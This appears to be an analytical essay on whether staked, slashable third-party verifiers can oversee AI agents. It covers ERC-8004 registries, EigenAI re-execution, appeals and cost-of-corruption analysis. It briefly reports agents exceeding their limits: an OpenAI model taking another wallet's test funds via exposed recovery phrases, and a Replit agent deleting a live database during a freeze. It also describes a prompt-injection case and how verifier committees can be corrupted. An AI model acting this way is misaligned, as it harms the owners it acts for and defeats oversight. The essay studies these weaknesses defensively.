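# Can Bonded Third-Party Verifiers Reliably Oversee AI Agents?

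## How bonded verification of AI agents is meant to work

Bonded verification is a way of overseeing AI agents in which outside parties put down a deposit, check what an agent did, and lose money if their verdict turns out to be false. An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts on somebody's behalf, such as by buying things, signing transactions or hiring other agents. The people it deals with usually cannot see inside the agent and have no history with the firm that runs it. A bank or a large platform could vouch for it, but then everybody would have to trust the bank or platform. Bonded verification relies on the deposit instead. The idea and most of the experience with it come from public blockchains, which pay strangers to maintain a shared ledger and make them lock up funds as a guarantee of good conduct.

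### One transfer, start to finish

Suppose a company gives an agent authority over $1 million of its reserves (all figures in this example are invented). The money sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds only when its coded conditions hold. The company has told the agent to place idle cash in one of a few approved funds and nowhere else. A separate firm, the operator, runs the agent's model and reports the agent's decisions. The operator has locked up a stake of $100,000, which it can lose for misconduct. Ten verifiers, independent of the company and the operator, have each staked $200,000, for a total of $2 million.

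The operator reports that the agent has decided to move the full $1 million to a particular address. The report contains the instructions, the data the model received, the model version and the output. The operator records a hash of the report on the blockchain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes, so the operator cannot rewrite the report later without detection. Before paying, the contract opens a challenge window, 24 hours in this example, in which anyone can dispute the result.

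If nobody challenges the result, the money moves when the window closes. Suppose a challenger, perhaps a rival firm or a professional, runs the same model on the same inputs and gets a different address because the operator has swapped in one of its own. The challenger posts a $5,000 bond, a deposit that backs this one challenge. The verifiers then re-run the job and vote, and six of the ten votes decide the outcome. If they uphold the challenge, the contract cancels the transfer and takes the operator's $100,000 stake. Taking a stake under a rule fixed in advance is called slashing. The challenger gets the bond back plus a reward from the slashed money, and the verifiers collect a fee. If they reject the challenge, the challenger forfeits the $5,000 and the transfer goes ahead. Without the bond, anyone could repeatedly freeze the company's money at no cost.

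The verifiers can lose their own $2 million only if they give a false verdict and somebody can show that it was false. If six of them approve the swapped address, some further procedure has to establish that they were wrong, such as a second, larger vote or a cryptographic proof that the contract can check by itself. Without such a procedure, nobody can take the verifiers' stakes.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on the economics of agent markets, lists three ways validation can reduce the expected gain from cheating: making cheating harder, making detection more likely, or attaching a financial penalty. The larger the penalty, the less likely detection needs to be. In the example, a successful swap earns the operator $1 million and a detected one costs it $100,000, so an operator who cares only about money will cheat unless the chance of getting caught exceeds about 91 percent (1,000,000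 divided by 1,100,000). Raising the operator's stake to $1 million lowers the threshold to 50 percent, but no stake will deter an operator who is sure that nobody will check.

### Checking on demand and checking everything

The scheme above uses optimistic verification, which accepts results by default and has the verifiers check one only when somebody disputes it. The alternative is a standing committee that votes on every result before any money moves.

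The usual argument for the optimistic version is that it costs less. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a month and each re-run costs a verifier $1. A ten-member committee that re-runs every action spends $10,000 a month. If the committee re-runs only disputed actions, and challengers dispute one in a hundred, it spends $100. But this comparison leaves out the challengers' costs. They must re-run many honest actions to find the dishonest ones, and they earn nothing from the honest ones.

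A committee needs an honest majority, whereas an optimistic scheme needs one honest, attentive challenger to dispute a wrong result and a reliable way to settle the dispute. In the running example, a vote settles the dispute, so the company depends on both the challenger and an honest majority of voters.

The waiting period also delays every honest transfer by 24 hours, which a company may accept for its reserves but would not accept for a trade at a quoted price. It protects only what the contract still holds. If an agent has already sent an email or deleted a database, the contract cannot undo the action.

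### Why a new service would rent its stake

On Ethereum, the blockchain most of these designs come from, the parties that maintain the ledger stake the network's currency, ether. A party that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger loses part of its stake, and the two signatures are the proof. Wrongdoing by a verifier of AI agents rarely leaves such direct proof. Somebody has to redo the work to show that "this address was the model's real output" is false, and a question such as whether the payment was wise requires judgement.

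A new verification service must first attract ten verifiers with $200,000 each to stake. It could issue its own token and ask people to lock that up, but a new token has few holders and an uncertain price. The price would probably collapse after a proven false verdict, just when the stake mattered. The service could instead ask for deposits in an established currency and pay depositors what they would earn elsewhere. At 5 percent a year, $2 million of stake would cost the service $100,000 annually, possibly before it has any customers.

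Restaking is the cheaper option. People who have already staked ether to secure Ethereum let the same ether guarantee the work of a second service, and accept that service's slashing rules as well as Ethereum's. They keep their Ethereum rewards, so the second service pays them only for the added risk and effort. If they want an extra 1 percent for that, its cost falls to $20,000. EigenLayer, which popularised restaking, is in effect a market for renting stake in this way, and its developers have built EigenAI on it, a service in which verifiers can re-run a language model's output. However, the same stake now backs two guarantees and can pay out in full on only one of them.

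### How the idea reached AI agents

By 2025, developers had common protocols that let AI agents use tools and exchange messages, and a payment method, x402, that let them pay within an ordinary web request. None of these helped an agent decide whether another agent it didn't know would do the job. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes an Ethereum standard to fill this gap. (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, a series of proposals for common smart-contract interfaces.) The standard defines three public registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for independent checks of their work.

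Proponents present bonded verification as a way to hold AI agents accountable without a central authority. *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust*, by Matos, reports that Ethereum's official account promised AI services that could "interoperate without gatekeepers". In The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*, Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, called the network uniquely placed to settle dealings between AIs. Proponents argue, roughly, that a marketplace that keeps the records can bury a rival's agent or change the rules, and that an agent that leaves has to start again from nothing. A public registry has no such owner, anyone may offer to verify, and code that all sides can read beforehand sets the penalty for lying. De Rossi and colleagues add that protection should grow with the value at risk, so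 client feedback might be enough for ordering a pizza, but a medical diagnosis would need stronger protection.

There is a strong case for checking agents with more than feedback. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every event from the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They also flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as coordinated fake accounts. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payment controls for agents, points out that nothing in the reputation mechanism caps what a buyer can lose by relying on a score. A company that entrusts $1 million to an agent would want a verifier to put some money behind its verdict, and a staked verifier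 of this kind would fit into the validation registry.

### What the validation registry records

In Ethereum's published specification, the agent's owner, or someone they authorise, files a request that names one verifier by its blockchain address. The request links to a file, stored elsewhere, with the inputs and outputs the verifier needs, and includes a hash of that file. Only the named verifier can respond, giving a number from 0 to 100 and, optionally, a link to its evidence and a label. It can respond more than once, so in the running example the verifiers could post a provisional pass when the challenge window opens and a final one when it closes.

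That address can belong to any of four kinds of verifier. Stakers can re-run the job, as in the example. A program can check a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that a computation ran correctly, without repeating the computation. Trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor, can sign a statement of what code it ran. Or a trusted judge can give an opinion. The registry stores the same sort of number for all four, although a 78 from a judge and a 78 from a proof system have little in common. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, the operator of one judging service argues for labels to tell such scores apart, and concedes that nobody can objectively slash a verifier for a single judgement as they can for a wrong re-run.

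The specification leaves incentives and slashing to "the specific validation protocol", so a system outside the registry would have to hold the verifiers' $2 million, run the 24-hour window and pay the challenger. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), a guide for developers, notes that the registry contract also has no escrow or timeout, so a request stays open if the named verifier never answers.

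The registry also does not test whether verifiers are honest. Matos asks who validates the validators, and expects a second market to develop in verifier reputations, staking and insurance. QuickNode argues that a captured verifier who gives every agent 95 or more leaves a visible pattern. That would expose a careless verifier, but a patient one could score a hundred small jobs honestly, lie about a $1 million transfer, and still have a history that looks excellent. The problem is worse because the agent's owner files the request and chooses the verifier. (QuickNode describes requests as open to anyone, but the specification does not.) A counterparty can refuse to deal until the agent passes a check by a verifier the counterparty trusts, but it cannot request that check through the registry.

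*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments for agents, is more modest than the launch publicity and denies that the purpose is to make trust unnecessary. That seems right, because the company in the example no longer has to take the operator's word but still has to make some assumption about the ten verifiers.

### Two later drafts

Chris Jenkins of the Pocket Network Foundation and three co-authors wrote *ERC-8294* because a single named address is a single point of failure, and bribing that one party makes the validation worthless. In their draft, the address belongs to a contract that represents a whole network. The client asks for a number of verifiers from a minimum number of separate firms by a deadline, and receives a bundle of signed verdicts. A network that cannot meet the request must refuse it rather than quietly supply less.

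Whoever assembles the bundle can leave verdicts out. Suppose the client in the running example asks for at least six responses and follows the majority of those it receives. If four verifiers approve the transfer and six reject it, an assembler who drops four of the rejections can deliver six validly signed verdicts, four in favour and two against. A contributor to the draft's discussion thread acknowledged that the first version cannot reveal such an omission and suggested remedies, including choosing the verifiers by a public formula so that anyone can see whose verdict is missing.

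Slashing remains an open question in the draft. The same thread describes a slashing scheme on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose currency has no value. Verifiers commit to a hidden answer and later reveal it, and they lose their stake if they stay silent or reveal a different answer. A verifier who commits to a lie and then reveals the same lie keeps its stake. The Pocket Network group also points out that a verifier can abandon its address after losing its whole stake, so it can't lose more than that stake.

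*ERC-8353* instead addresses when anyone may rely on a particular claim. A claim starts as "offered", becomes "verified" once enough third parties have endorsed it, and ends as "settled", after which nobody can revoke it. Each endorsement's weight must derive from the verifier's own verified record, so endorsements from many new accounts add little. Nobody can endorse their own claim. *ERC-8353* leaves the weighting formula and the size of penalties to whoever builds the system, and one version in the reference code uses no stake at all, although the word "staked" is in the title. The person who triggers a revocation never receives the slashed money. This removes the profit from false accusations, but it also removes the reward that motivated the challenger in the running example.

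In the discussion of that draft, a participant who runs a verification service posted a signed verdict to show that strangers could check it. The author pointed out that the post lacked some of the data needed for a full check. When the participant went back for the missing data, it was gone from all three servers that had carried it. The signature was still valid, but nobody could confirm what it had been attached to. The validation registry has the same weakness, because it stores hashes and relies on others to keep the files.

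### How much of this is in use

The validation registry appears to have been deployed very little. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in late April as running only on test networks, pending work on the trusted-hardware part. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on any of their three main networks up to May 13. In July, 0G Labs (2026) described its own rollout of the standard and named the identity and reputation contracts but no validation contract. It is unclear whether the registry has gone live anywhere since. ERC-8294 and ERC-8353 are drafts. According to its author, ERC-8353 draws its design from two working systems, a marketplace for agent tasks and a registry of credentials.

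The identity registry has grown enormously, but few registrations seem to lead to a working agent. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registrations. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file and at least one live address where the agent could be reached. *Where anyone was rated*, a page from the small analytics site ASPERN, showed a running count of about 2.4 million by early December. The site also probed 2,520 of the servers behind registered agents on December 2, and 369 returned a normal response.

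Bonded verification does not need the registry, and some developers have built their own systems for it. One project described in the *ERC-8004* discussion is a marketplace that holds a client's payment in escrow and sends disputes to a contract called BisectionCourt. Watchers must post a stake to register, and the system can slash that stake.

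## What a bonded verifier can and cannot check

Suppose the $1 million in the running example goes to the wrong place. The operator may have replaced the model's answer with its own address. The model may have picked an address outside the company's list of approved funds, or an approved fund that any careful treasurer would have avoided. Verifiers investigating the loss therefore have three separate questions to answer: did the declared model produce this output, did the action stay within the agent's authorisation, and was the action right?

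The evidence is strongest for a swapped answer, weaker for a breach of authorisation, and weakest for a bad investment. A verifier can expose a swapped answer by running the model again and comparing the two outputs. It can expose a breach of authorisation by comparing a record of what the agent did with a written rule, if the record is complete and someone wrote the rule. It can only argue that a permitted investment was bad, and honest verifiers may disagree. Slashing needs evidence that people who don't trust each other will all accept, so it suits swapped answers best and bad investments worst.

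### Running the model again

In *EigenAI* (2026), Alves, Stephens and colleagues describe how verifiers can check a model's output by repeating the work. The client first signs a request that fixes everything that could change the result: the model, the software and driver versions, the type of graphics processor (GPU), the method of choosing each word, and the seed. The seed is the number the software uses to generate the randomness in the model's word choices, so the same seed gives the same choices. If the operator could pick the seed, it could try different ones until the model named an address the operator liked.

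The operator runs the model under those settings and signs a receipt that contains hashes of the request and the output. It publishes the receipt, with the encrypted request and output, on EigenDA, a network that keeps such records available. During the challenge window that follows, anyone can recruit a few randomly chosen verifiers to re-run the job as a "light audit", which costs little but cannot lead to slashing. A full challenge goes to a larger committee sampled according to stake.

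Each committee member starts an enclave, a form of trusted hardware whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The key to the encrypted log is split among parties that release their pieces only to an enclave that can prove it is running the approved software. Inside the enclave, the verifier's software decrypts the log, re-runs the model and votes on whether its output matches the operator's byte for byte. If at least two thirds of the votes confirm a match, the result stands. Otherwise, the operator loses stake and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

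Alves and colleagues write that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the committee's vote decides the penalty. As written, their rule requires an operator to win two thirds of the votes to clear itself, so four dishonest verifiers in a committee of ten could make an honest operator lose its stake. The design assumes that two thirds of all stake behaves honestly, but a small random committee can still contain too many dishonest members.

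Byte-for-byte comparison also requires honest operators running the same model on the same input to get identical outputs, and in normal operation they sometimes don't. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total, which can change the word the model picks. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of model outputs, reports that 4 of 20 repeat runs of the same model on the same input differed from the first run.

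Alves and colleagues removed this variation by fixing the order of the additions and pinning every software version. They tested the result on two separate machines with NVIDIA H100 processors, using 1,000 prompts that covered summarisation, reasoning and code generation. Every hash matched across 10,000 runs, and the extra delay was about 1.8 percent. When they compared an H100 with the older A100, no run matched. The hash covered both the words and the model's numerical scores for candidate words. Those scores differed by roughly 0.0000001, so the two processors may often have produced the same text and still failed the comparison.

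This is convincing evidence that the method works on identical hardware, although the developers tested only two machines and controlled both. Faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until the team turned on error correction, so in a live system an honest operator with a bad memory chip would look the same as one who was cheating.

The need for identical processors shrinks the pool of possible verifiers. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes to 0 on one NVIDIA processor and 0.0020 on another. However, Cankaya (2026) shows in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that software can emulate the rounding of several NVIDIA processors and reproduce a model's output exactly without identical hardware, as long as the verifier has enough detail about the original run. EigenCloud's earlier blog post, *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, attributes the mismatch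 to "physics" and presents it as something its developers cannot engineer around.

It is less clear how much of the bonded part of EigenAI is in use. The blog post calls the service live and describes challenges and slashing in the present tense. But EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview*, the service's documentation as of April 2026, describes users with an H100 repeating their own requests and lists third-party checks as a target for a later release.

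Even in full operation, the system would prove only that the operator ran the job faithfully. Suppose the agent reads a document with a hidden instruction to send the money elsewhere, and the model follows it. Ten honest verifiers re-run the job, the model follows the instruction each time, and all ten correctly clear the operator, who did not cheat. They do not check whether the transfer was wise, authorised or harmful. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, calls it a category error to infer from valid cryptography that an answer makes sense, and notes that an enclave will faithfully run an agent whose reasoning somebody has hijacked.

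Rerunning a prediction-market judge would reveal tampering but not bias, because the rerun would reproduce any bias exactly. EigenCloud nevertheless promises judges that end disputes over "whether the model was biased or tampered with".

### Live web pages, tools and closed models

An agent usually relies on information that can change. It may look up a price, read a web page or call another company's software, and the price or page may have changed by the time a verifier repeats the job. EigenAI's request can include a hash of outside documents, so that verifiers work from the same copies as the operator. The hash stops the operator from altering a document afterwards, but it does not show that the original document was genuine.

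In the running example, the operator could leave the model alone and edit the web page from which the agent takes the fund's address. The model would then return the operator's address, and the verifiers, given the same doctored page, would get the same address and vote for a match. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that agents with outside tools need recorded transcripts, and they plan to add signed logs of external calls to the receipts. A signature from the website would show where the page came from, but one from the operator would only commit the operator to its own version of events.

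Few websites sign their pages, but Shi and Joo (2025) suggest in *Operator* that a seller in a private share sale could use a method called zkTLS to prove what a share registrar's website holds about them. An agent's operator could in principle do the same for a price or an address. The proof would show that the data came from the website, but the data could still be wrong.

A verifier cannot re-run a closed model, because its weights (the numbers that define it) are secret. EigenAI serves only open-source models, but the market-research firm Sacra reports that EigenCloud's kit for building agents can also send requests to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's Gemini. EigenAI's committee could not re-run those requests.

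A provider can save money by quietly serving a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services that claimed to run Llama, Meta's open model, gave answers that did not fit the published weights. *One Token Is Enough* offers a statistical fingerprint for spotting such substitutions, based on how often a model gives each possible one-word answer to an ordinary question. For open models, *DiFR* (2025) replays a sample of a provider's answers on a trusted copy of the model, allowing for small numerical differences.

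Both methods can expose a provider that habitually serves the wrong model. They offer less protection against an operator that answers 999 requests honestly and changes the address in the thousandth, a $1 million transfer. A statistical anomaly is also a weaker basis for taking somebody's stake than a mismatch between two files that should be identical.

Cryptographic proofs could fill this gap, since a verifier can check one without seeing the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one proof for a single run of Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, took 46 seconds to check. Producing the run and its proof took about 13.9 hours. The proof covers only a sample of the model's layers, so it takes less computation than a full proof would. Closed models may also be getting easier to check. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports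 that Anthropic has released an open-source tool for this purpose, under the label "intermediate progress". Even a perfect version of the tool would establish only which model answered.

### Whether the agent had permission

Some limits need no verifiers. If the contract that holds the company's money also holds the list of approved funds, it can block payments to any other address. Verifiers become useful when a limit depends on facts the contract cannot access, such as what the agent did inside the company's systems.

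WachAI, a project developing staked verification for agents, proposes putting such limits in a "mandate", a machine-readable agreement that the client and the agent both sign before work begins. Its white paper gives the example of a currency swap. The agent may exchange 1 ether for USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, at a price no more than 0.5 percent worse than expected. It must send the proceeds to one named address and finish within 20 minutes. A verifier can compare each term with the transaction on the blockchain, so a breach is nearly as easy to prove as a swapped output.

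When an agent acts off the blockchain, the difficulty is getting a reliable record of what it did. *Right to History* (2026) argues that existing agent frameworks have rules about what an agent may do but keep no record that an outsider could verify. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a gateway that every action must pass through and a log that reveals any later alteration. It proves that nobody can pass off an unauthorised action as valid without forging a signature, breaking the hash function or exploiting a failure in the deployment. Deployment failures are the main concern, because an agent that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry in the log.

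A complete record can also mislead a verifier. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds*, reports that an OpenAI research model got into another wallet on Ethereum's test network by using publicly exposed recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that gives whoever has it full control of a wallet. Nobody had given the model permission to use the wallet, but the network accepts any transaction signed with the right key, so a verifier who checked only signatures would have found nothing wrong.

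Translating what a company wants from plain language into formal constraints is another source of error, because no later check can catch what the constraints leave out. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), by Xia, Li and colleagues, treats this translation as a separate function from proof of computation and permission. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which sets out conditions for releasing a high-risk action, states that its approval step does not establish that the system understood the person's intent, that the evidence was true or that the outcome was correct.

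The slashing rule must also specify who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. If the operator ran the model faithfully, the model chose the forbidden address, but the model has no money to lose. A rule could still make the operator pay, which would give it a reason to run safer models, but this would penalize the operator for a bad result rather than for lying.

### Whether the action was right

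The WachAI team concedes that a single check can seldom establish whether an agent did the right thing. Tests can settle whether a program works, but the quality of a text or the soundness of a recommendation depends on the client's preferences and on what people in the field expect. WachAI proposes that the mandate state what counts as success, and a challenger must then show that the verifier's verdict was wrong or harmful by those terms. Part of the question then becomes whether the agent complied with the mandate, which leaves out anything the client forgot to mention. If the mandate permits four funds and one of them has just stopped paying withdrawals, an agent that puts the full $1 million in that fund has still complied.

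No one can prove in advance that the model will choose well, either. Xia and colleagues point out that a language model with 13 billion parameters is beyond current proof systems, although a simple rule-following bot can be formally checked against its specification.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents with different owners, in which the type of check depends on the task. A hash check tests whether the output matches a fingerprint or formal proof. A redundant check has three parties do the same task and accepts the result if two agree. A person reviews the output of tasks that need an opinion. The table gives the paper's figures for each check's chance of detection, where 1 means certain.

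| Misconduct | Hash check | Two of three agree | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting a different output | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Keeping the format but subtly changing the meaning | about 0 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Manipulating fees or computing resources | about 0 | about 0 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Deliberately running slowly | about 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 or more |

The near-zero figure for a subtle change of meaning follows from how hashes work, because a misleading answer still matches its own hash. The other figures are assumptions. Ruan and Zhang had not finished their experiments, and they describe all the paper's claims as hypotheses, although they calculate stakes from these numbers. The ranking is plausible, but the difference between 0.67 and 0.70 is too uncertain to use in setting a real deposit. Ruan and Zhang also accept that no stake, however large, deters misconduct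 that no check can detect.

Ruan and Zhang's method of combining the three checkers also looks too generous. They assume that each checker has a 50 percent chance of noticing a subtle manipulation and conclude that the three together catch it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³), which is the chance that at least one notices. But two approvals out of three let the output through, so at least two checkers must notice the manipulation to block it. The chance of that is 50 percent, the same as for one checker working alone. At the pessimistic end of the range, where each notices 33 percent of the time, a majority notices in about a quarter of cases, while Ruan and Zhang's formula gives 70 percent. At that rate, using five checkers instead of three, as they recommend for high-value work, would lower the majority's chance of noticing to about a fifth.

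These calculations also assume that the checkers make their mistakes independently. Three checkers built on the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes. Ruan and Zhang calculate that three checkers whose judgements always coincide are no better than one, and they suggest using models from different companies.

### Appeals against a verdict

If verifiers can be wrong, someone has to be able to challenge them. Shi and Joo build their protocol, Operator, around appeals. A client publishes a task with its data, goal and permitted methods. An agent posts a bond, does the work and submits the result with supporting evidence. If a challenger disputes the result, the network selects one or more verifiers, who commit to a hidden ruling before revealing it. The ruling then has its own challenge window, during which another challenger can appeal it to a new set of verifiers. If they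 overturn it, the earlier verifiers lose money.

Escalation ends when nobody challenges a result or ruling within the challenge window. The unchallenged decision may be correct, but it may also stand because nobody checked it, because another challenge would have cost more than it could win, or because challengers expected the next verifiers to make the same mistake. Shi and Joo address most of these problems by assuming that at least one participant can find and demonstrate any error at finite cost, and that a challenge remains profitable at every level of appeal. They limit the protocol to "tractably falsifiable tasks" and ask for verifiers who don't all share the same preconceptions. They report no experiments.

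The penalty for erroneous verifiers has a related weakness, because in practice "erroneous" means that a later panel disagreed. An honest verifier has little to fear in a dispute over a repeatable computation, since the panel can rerun it and compare the outputs byte for byte. But if the dispute is about the merits of an investment, the panel has only its own opinion, and a verifier who wants to keep the bond does best to predict that opinion. Staked votes on questions of judgement have the same problem.

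Shi and Joo expect appeals to work better as language models improve, because errors will become easier to find. That seems right for software, where a challenger can prove an error with an input that makes the program fail. It is less obvious elsewhere, because a better model can also help a dishonest agent produce errors that look like honest work.

### Checks before and after the action

Alves and colleagues recommend verifiable outputs most strongly where an agent's output triggers an irreversible action, and they give trading bots as an example. But a trade at a quoted price cannot wait out a long challenge window. The currency swap in the WachAI white paper has to finish within 20 minutes, far less time than the 13.9-hour run in *Seal, Then Sample*.

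In AgentCity, a task cannot begin until the tasks it depends on have passed verification. If a check requires human review, everything downstream waits for a person to approve it. WachAI can likewise hold an agent's fee in escrow until a verifier accepts the work, but others can dispute that acceptance for up to seven days after. If a verifier wrongly approves the work on Monday and a challenger proves the mistake on Thursday, the agent already has the money. The verifier loses rank and possibly stake, but the white paper describes no way to recover the payment.

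Escrow also protects only the fee. The WachAI white paper opens with a coding agent from the software company Replit that reportedly ignored an instruction to freeze all changes and deleted a live database. To prevent the deletion, a check would have had to intercept the agent's command and finish before it ran. That leaves time to apply a fixed rule, such as a ban on deletions during a freeze, but hardly enough to assemble a committee, re-run a model and hear an appeal.

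Slashing can punish whoever caused the damage and perhaps deter others, but it may do little for the victim. Under EigenAI's rules, part of the slashed stake goes to the challenger and the verifiers as a reward, and the system can burn the rest or send it to EigenLayer's treasury. If the company in the running example lost its $1 million, it would receive part of the operator's $100,000 only by filing the challenge itself.

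## Comparing the cost of corrupting verifiers with the profit

Slashing deters a false verdict only if the attacker loses more from it than they gain. Suppose an attacker secretly owns six of the ten verifiers in the running example. The six approve the swapped address, and the attacker steals $1 million from the contract. When somebody proves the verdict false, each of the six loses its $200,000 stake, $1.2 million in all, so the attacker ends up with a net loss of $200,000.

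In general, a verdict is safe against an attacker who wants only money if

αS > π

where S is the stake behind the verdict, α is the share of that stake an attacker must control to decide it, and π is the most the attacker can gain. The left-hand side is the cost of corruption. In the example, α is 0.6 and S is $2 million, so the cost is $1.2 million against a profit of $1 million. An outsider who bribes the six verifiers would have to cover the same loss, unless the bribe is cleverly designed.

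The inequality treats slashing as certain. By the time anyone proves the verdict false, the attacker already has the money. If the chance of proving it false is 80 percent, the expected loss is $960,000 and the attack is profitable. The attacker breaks even at a chance of about 83 percent.

A fall in the price of the staked asset can also erase the margin. If the verifiers stake ether and the company holds dollars, a 17 percent fall in ether brings the cost of corruption below $1 million. Ether rose 71 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Daodu, 2026, *Ethereum Beat Bitcoin All Quarter*), and a 42 percent fall would undo that rise. *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2024), which evaluates EigenLayer, reserves the term "robust security" for systems whose cost of corruption is much greater than any potential profit.

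The value of α depends on which false verdict the attacker needs. Under EigenAI's two-thirds rule, clearing a forged output takes seven votes in a committee of ten. But if six dishonest verifiers can get around the enclaves that run the check, they could wait for a challenge to an honest result, vote the result down and, as the majority, replace it with a forged address. An attacker would take the cheaper route, so α is effectively 0.6 there too.

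S must also be money that the verifiers can lose. Alves and colleagues advertise "millions of restaked ETH" behind EigenAI, but the only automatic penalty they specify falls on the operator. Against colluding verifiers they rely on a social fork, in which the restakers agree to adopt a version of the ledger that penalises the culprits. The restakers might do that after an attack on the whole network, but they seem unlikely to do it over one company's $1 million. Without a fork, the verifiers lose nothing.

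### Why Ethereum survived with too little stake

In June 2023, Ethereum's ledger held about $410 billion in assets, while its validators, the parties that maintain the ledger, had staked about $33 billion. An attacker needs a third of the stake, or $11 billion, to make the ledger contradict itself. If π were the value of everything on the ledger, Ethereum would have failed the test by a factor of 37, but it kept working. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) try to explain why in *STAKESURE*. All three worked at Eigen Labs, the developer of EigenLayer, so they had a commercial interest in this way of measuring security.

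The one-third figure comes from the voting rule. A version of the ledger becomes final when validators with two thirds of the stake sign it. If two conflicting versions both become final, validators with at least a third of the stake must have signed both, and they can lose stake for it.

Most security proofs for blockchains assume that up to some fraction of validators may do anything and that the rest follow the rules. Deb and colleagues object that this leaves out financial incentives. Most Ethereum validators already run a modified program, MEV-Boost, because it earns them more than the standard one. Equilibrium models from game theory do include financial incentives, and are used to check whether a validator does best by following the rules when all the others do. But these models leave out outsiders who pay validators to cheat, and they assume that validators decide independently, when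 some may belong to a cartel.

Corruption analysis compares the least that any attacker would have to lose or pay with the most that any attacker could gain, without predicting what validators will do. The attacker may be one validator, a group or an outsider with bribes. Researchers had previously applied this analysis to Augur and Kleros, two systems in which token holders vote on disputed questions.

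Deb and colleagues count only slashed stake as the cost of corrupting validators. They give the threat of a token price collapse almost no deterrent value, because a collapse hurts honest and corrupt validators alike and so gives no individual validator a reason to refuse a bribe.

Most of the paper is about the profit from corruption, π. Corrupt validators cannot simply award themselves the $410 billion, because everyone who runs the full Ethereum software checks each block and would reject an invalid one. They can still finalise two conflicting versions of the ledger, each valid on its own. Deb and colleagues therefore call it a mistake to conclude that π is zero and that the amount of stake does not matter.

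Suppose an attacker deposits $50 million of ether at an exchange, sells it and withdraws the dollars. The attacker then publishes a second final version of the ledger, in which the deposit never happened. If users adopt the second version, the attacker has both the ether and the dollars.

This works only if users can't tell which version came first. Once one version has stood unopposed for long enough, users will reject a later one. Deb and colleagues call this interval the reversion period. Only transactions made within it can be reversed, and reversing most of them causes no loss. If two people swap tokens on Ethereum and the swap is reversed, each gets the original tokens back. The risk is in transactions that are partly carried out elsewhere, such as a payout from an exchange or a transfer over a bridge, which is a system for moving assets between blockchains.

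An exchange can remove even that danger by waiting until the reversion period has passed before it pays out. A bridge has to wait somewhat longer, because an attacker might keep evidence of the conflicting version off the receiving blockchain for a while. The test for Ethereum then becomes

S/3 > the most that exchanges, bridges and the like pay out, without waiting, in any one reversion period

This is a good explanation of why $11 billion could protect $410 billion, but it is not a measurement. To calculate the right-hand side, one would need to know how much each exchange pays out early, and Deb and colleagues concede that an exchange can hide this. (They propose that exchanges buy insurance against the risk, which would reveal the amount.)

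The cost of corrupting Ethereum's validators has grown since 2023. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) puts the total stake at 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026. At the price of about $2,070 in EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026), that stake is worth about $91 billion, and a third of it about $30 billion.

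### Agents' actions are the ones that stay at risk

Little of this narrowing helps a company that relies on verified agents. Ethereum's validators can't steal everything because thousands of other computers check their work and refuse invalid blocks. The contract in the running example has no such protection. It pays when six verifiers approve, and Ethereum's validators will process the payment because it is valid under the contract's rules. π therefore includes everything the verdict controls.

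The company also cannot expect a reversal, because an agent's emails, shipments and deletions have effects outside any ledger. In Deb and colleagues' terms, nearly everything a company would want an agent to do in the outside world is the risky kind of transaction. Therefore, π is hardest to reduce for the irreversible actions that Alves and colleagues most recommend verifying.

The 24-hour challenge window works like the exchange's delay, because the contract holds the money until the window closes. The delay protects the exchange because people outside the corrupted group of validators will have settled on one version of the ledger by the time it pays. But if the same six corrupt verifiers also rule on every challenge, the company can wait a week and still lose its money. The delay helps the company only if somebody else, perhaps its own treasurer, can overrule the verifiers before it ends.

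Deb and colleagues add up the value of all the transactions in a reversion period. The total matters when a verification service has many clients. Suppose ten companies each have an agent with $1 million and all rely on the same ten verifiers. An attacker who controls six of the verifiers can approve ten false transfers before any verifier is slashed. The profit is $10 million, while the cost is still $1.2 million. Yet each company could compare that cost with its own $1 million transfer and conclude that the transfer was safe.

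The service could limit the total value that its verifiers approve in any period. For ten verifiers with $2 million between them, the limit would have to stay below $1.2 million, which is barely enough for one client. The total would have to include every action whose verdict could still be proved false, but only after the damage was done, so slower detection would mean a lower limit.

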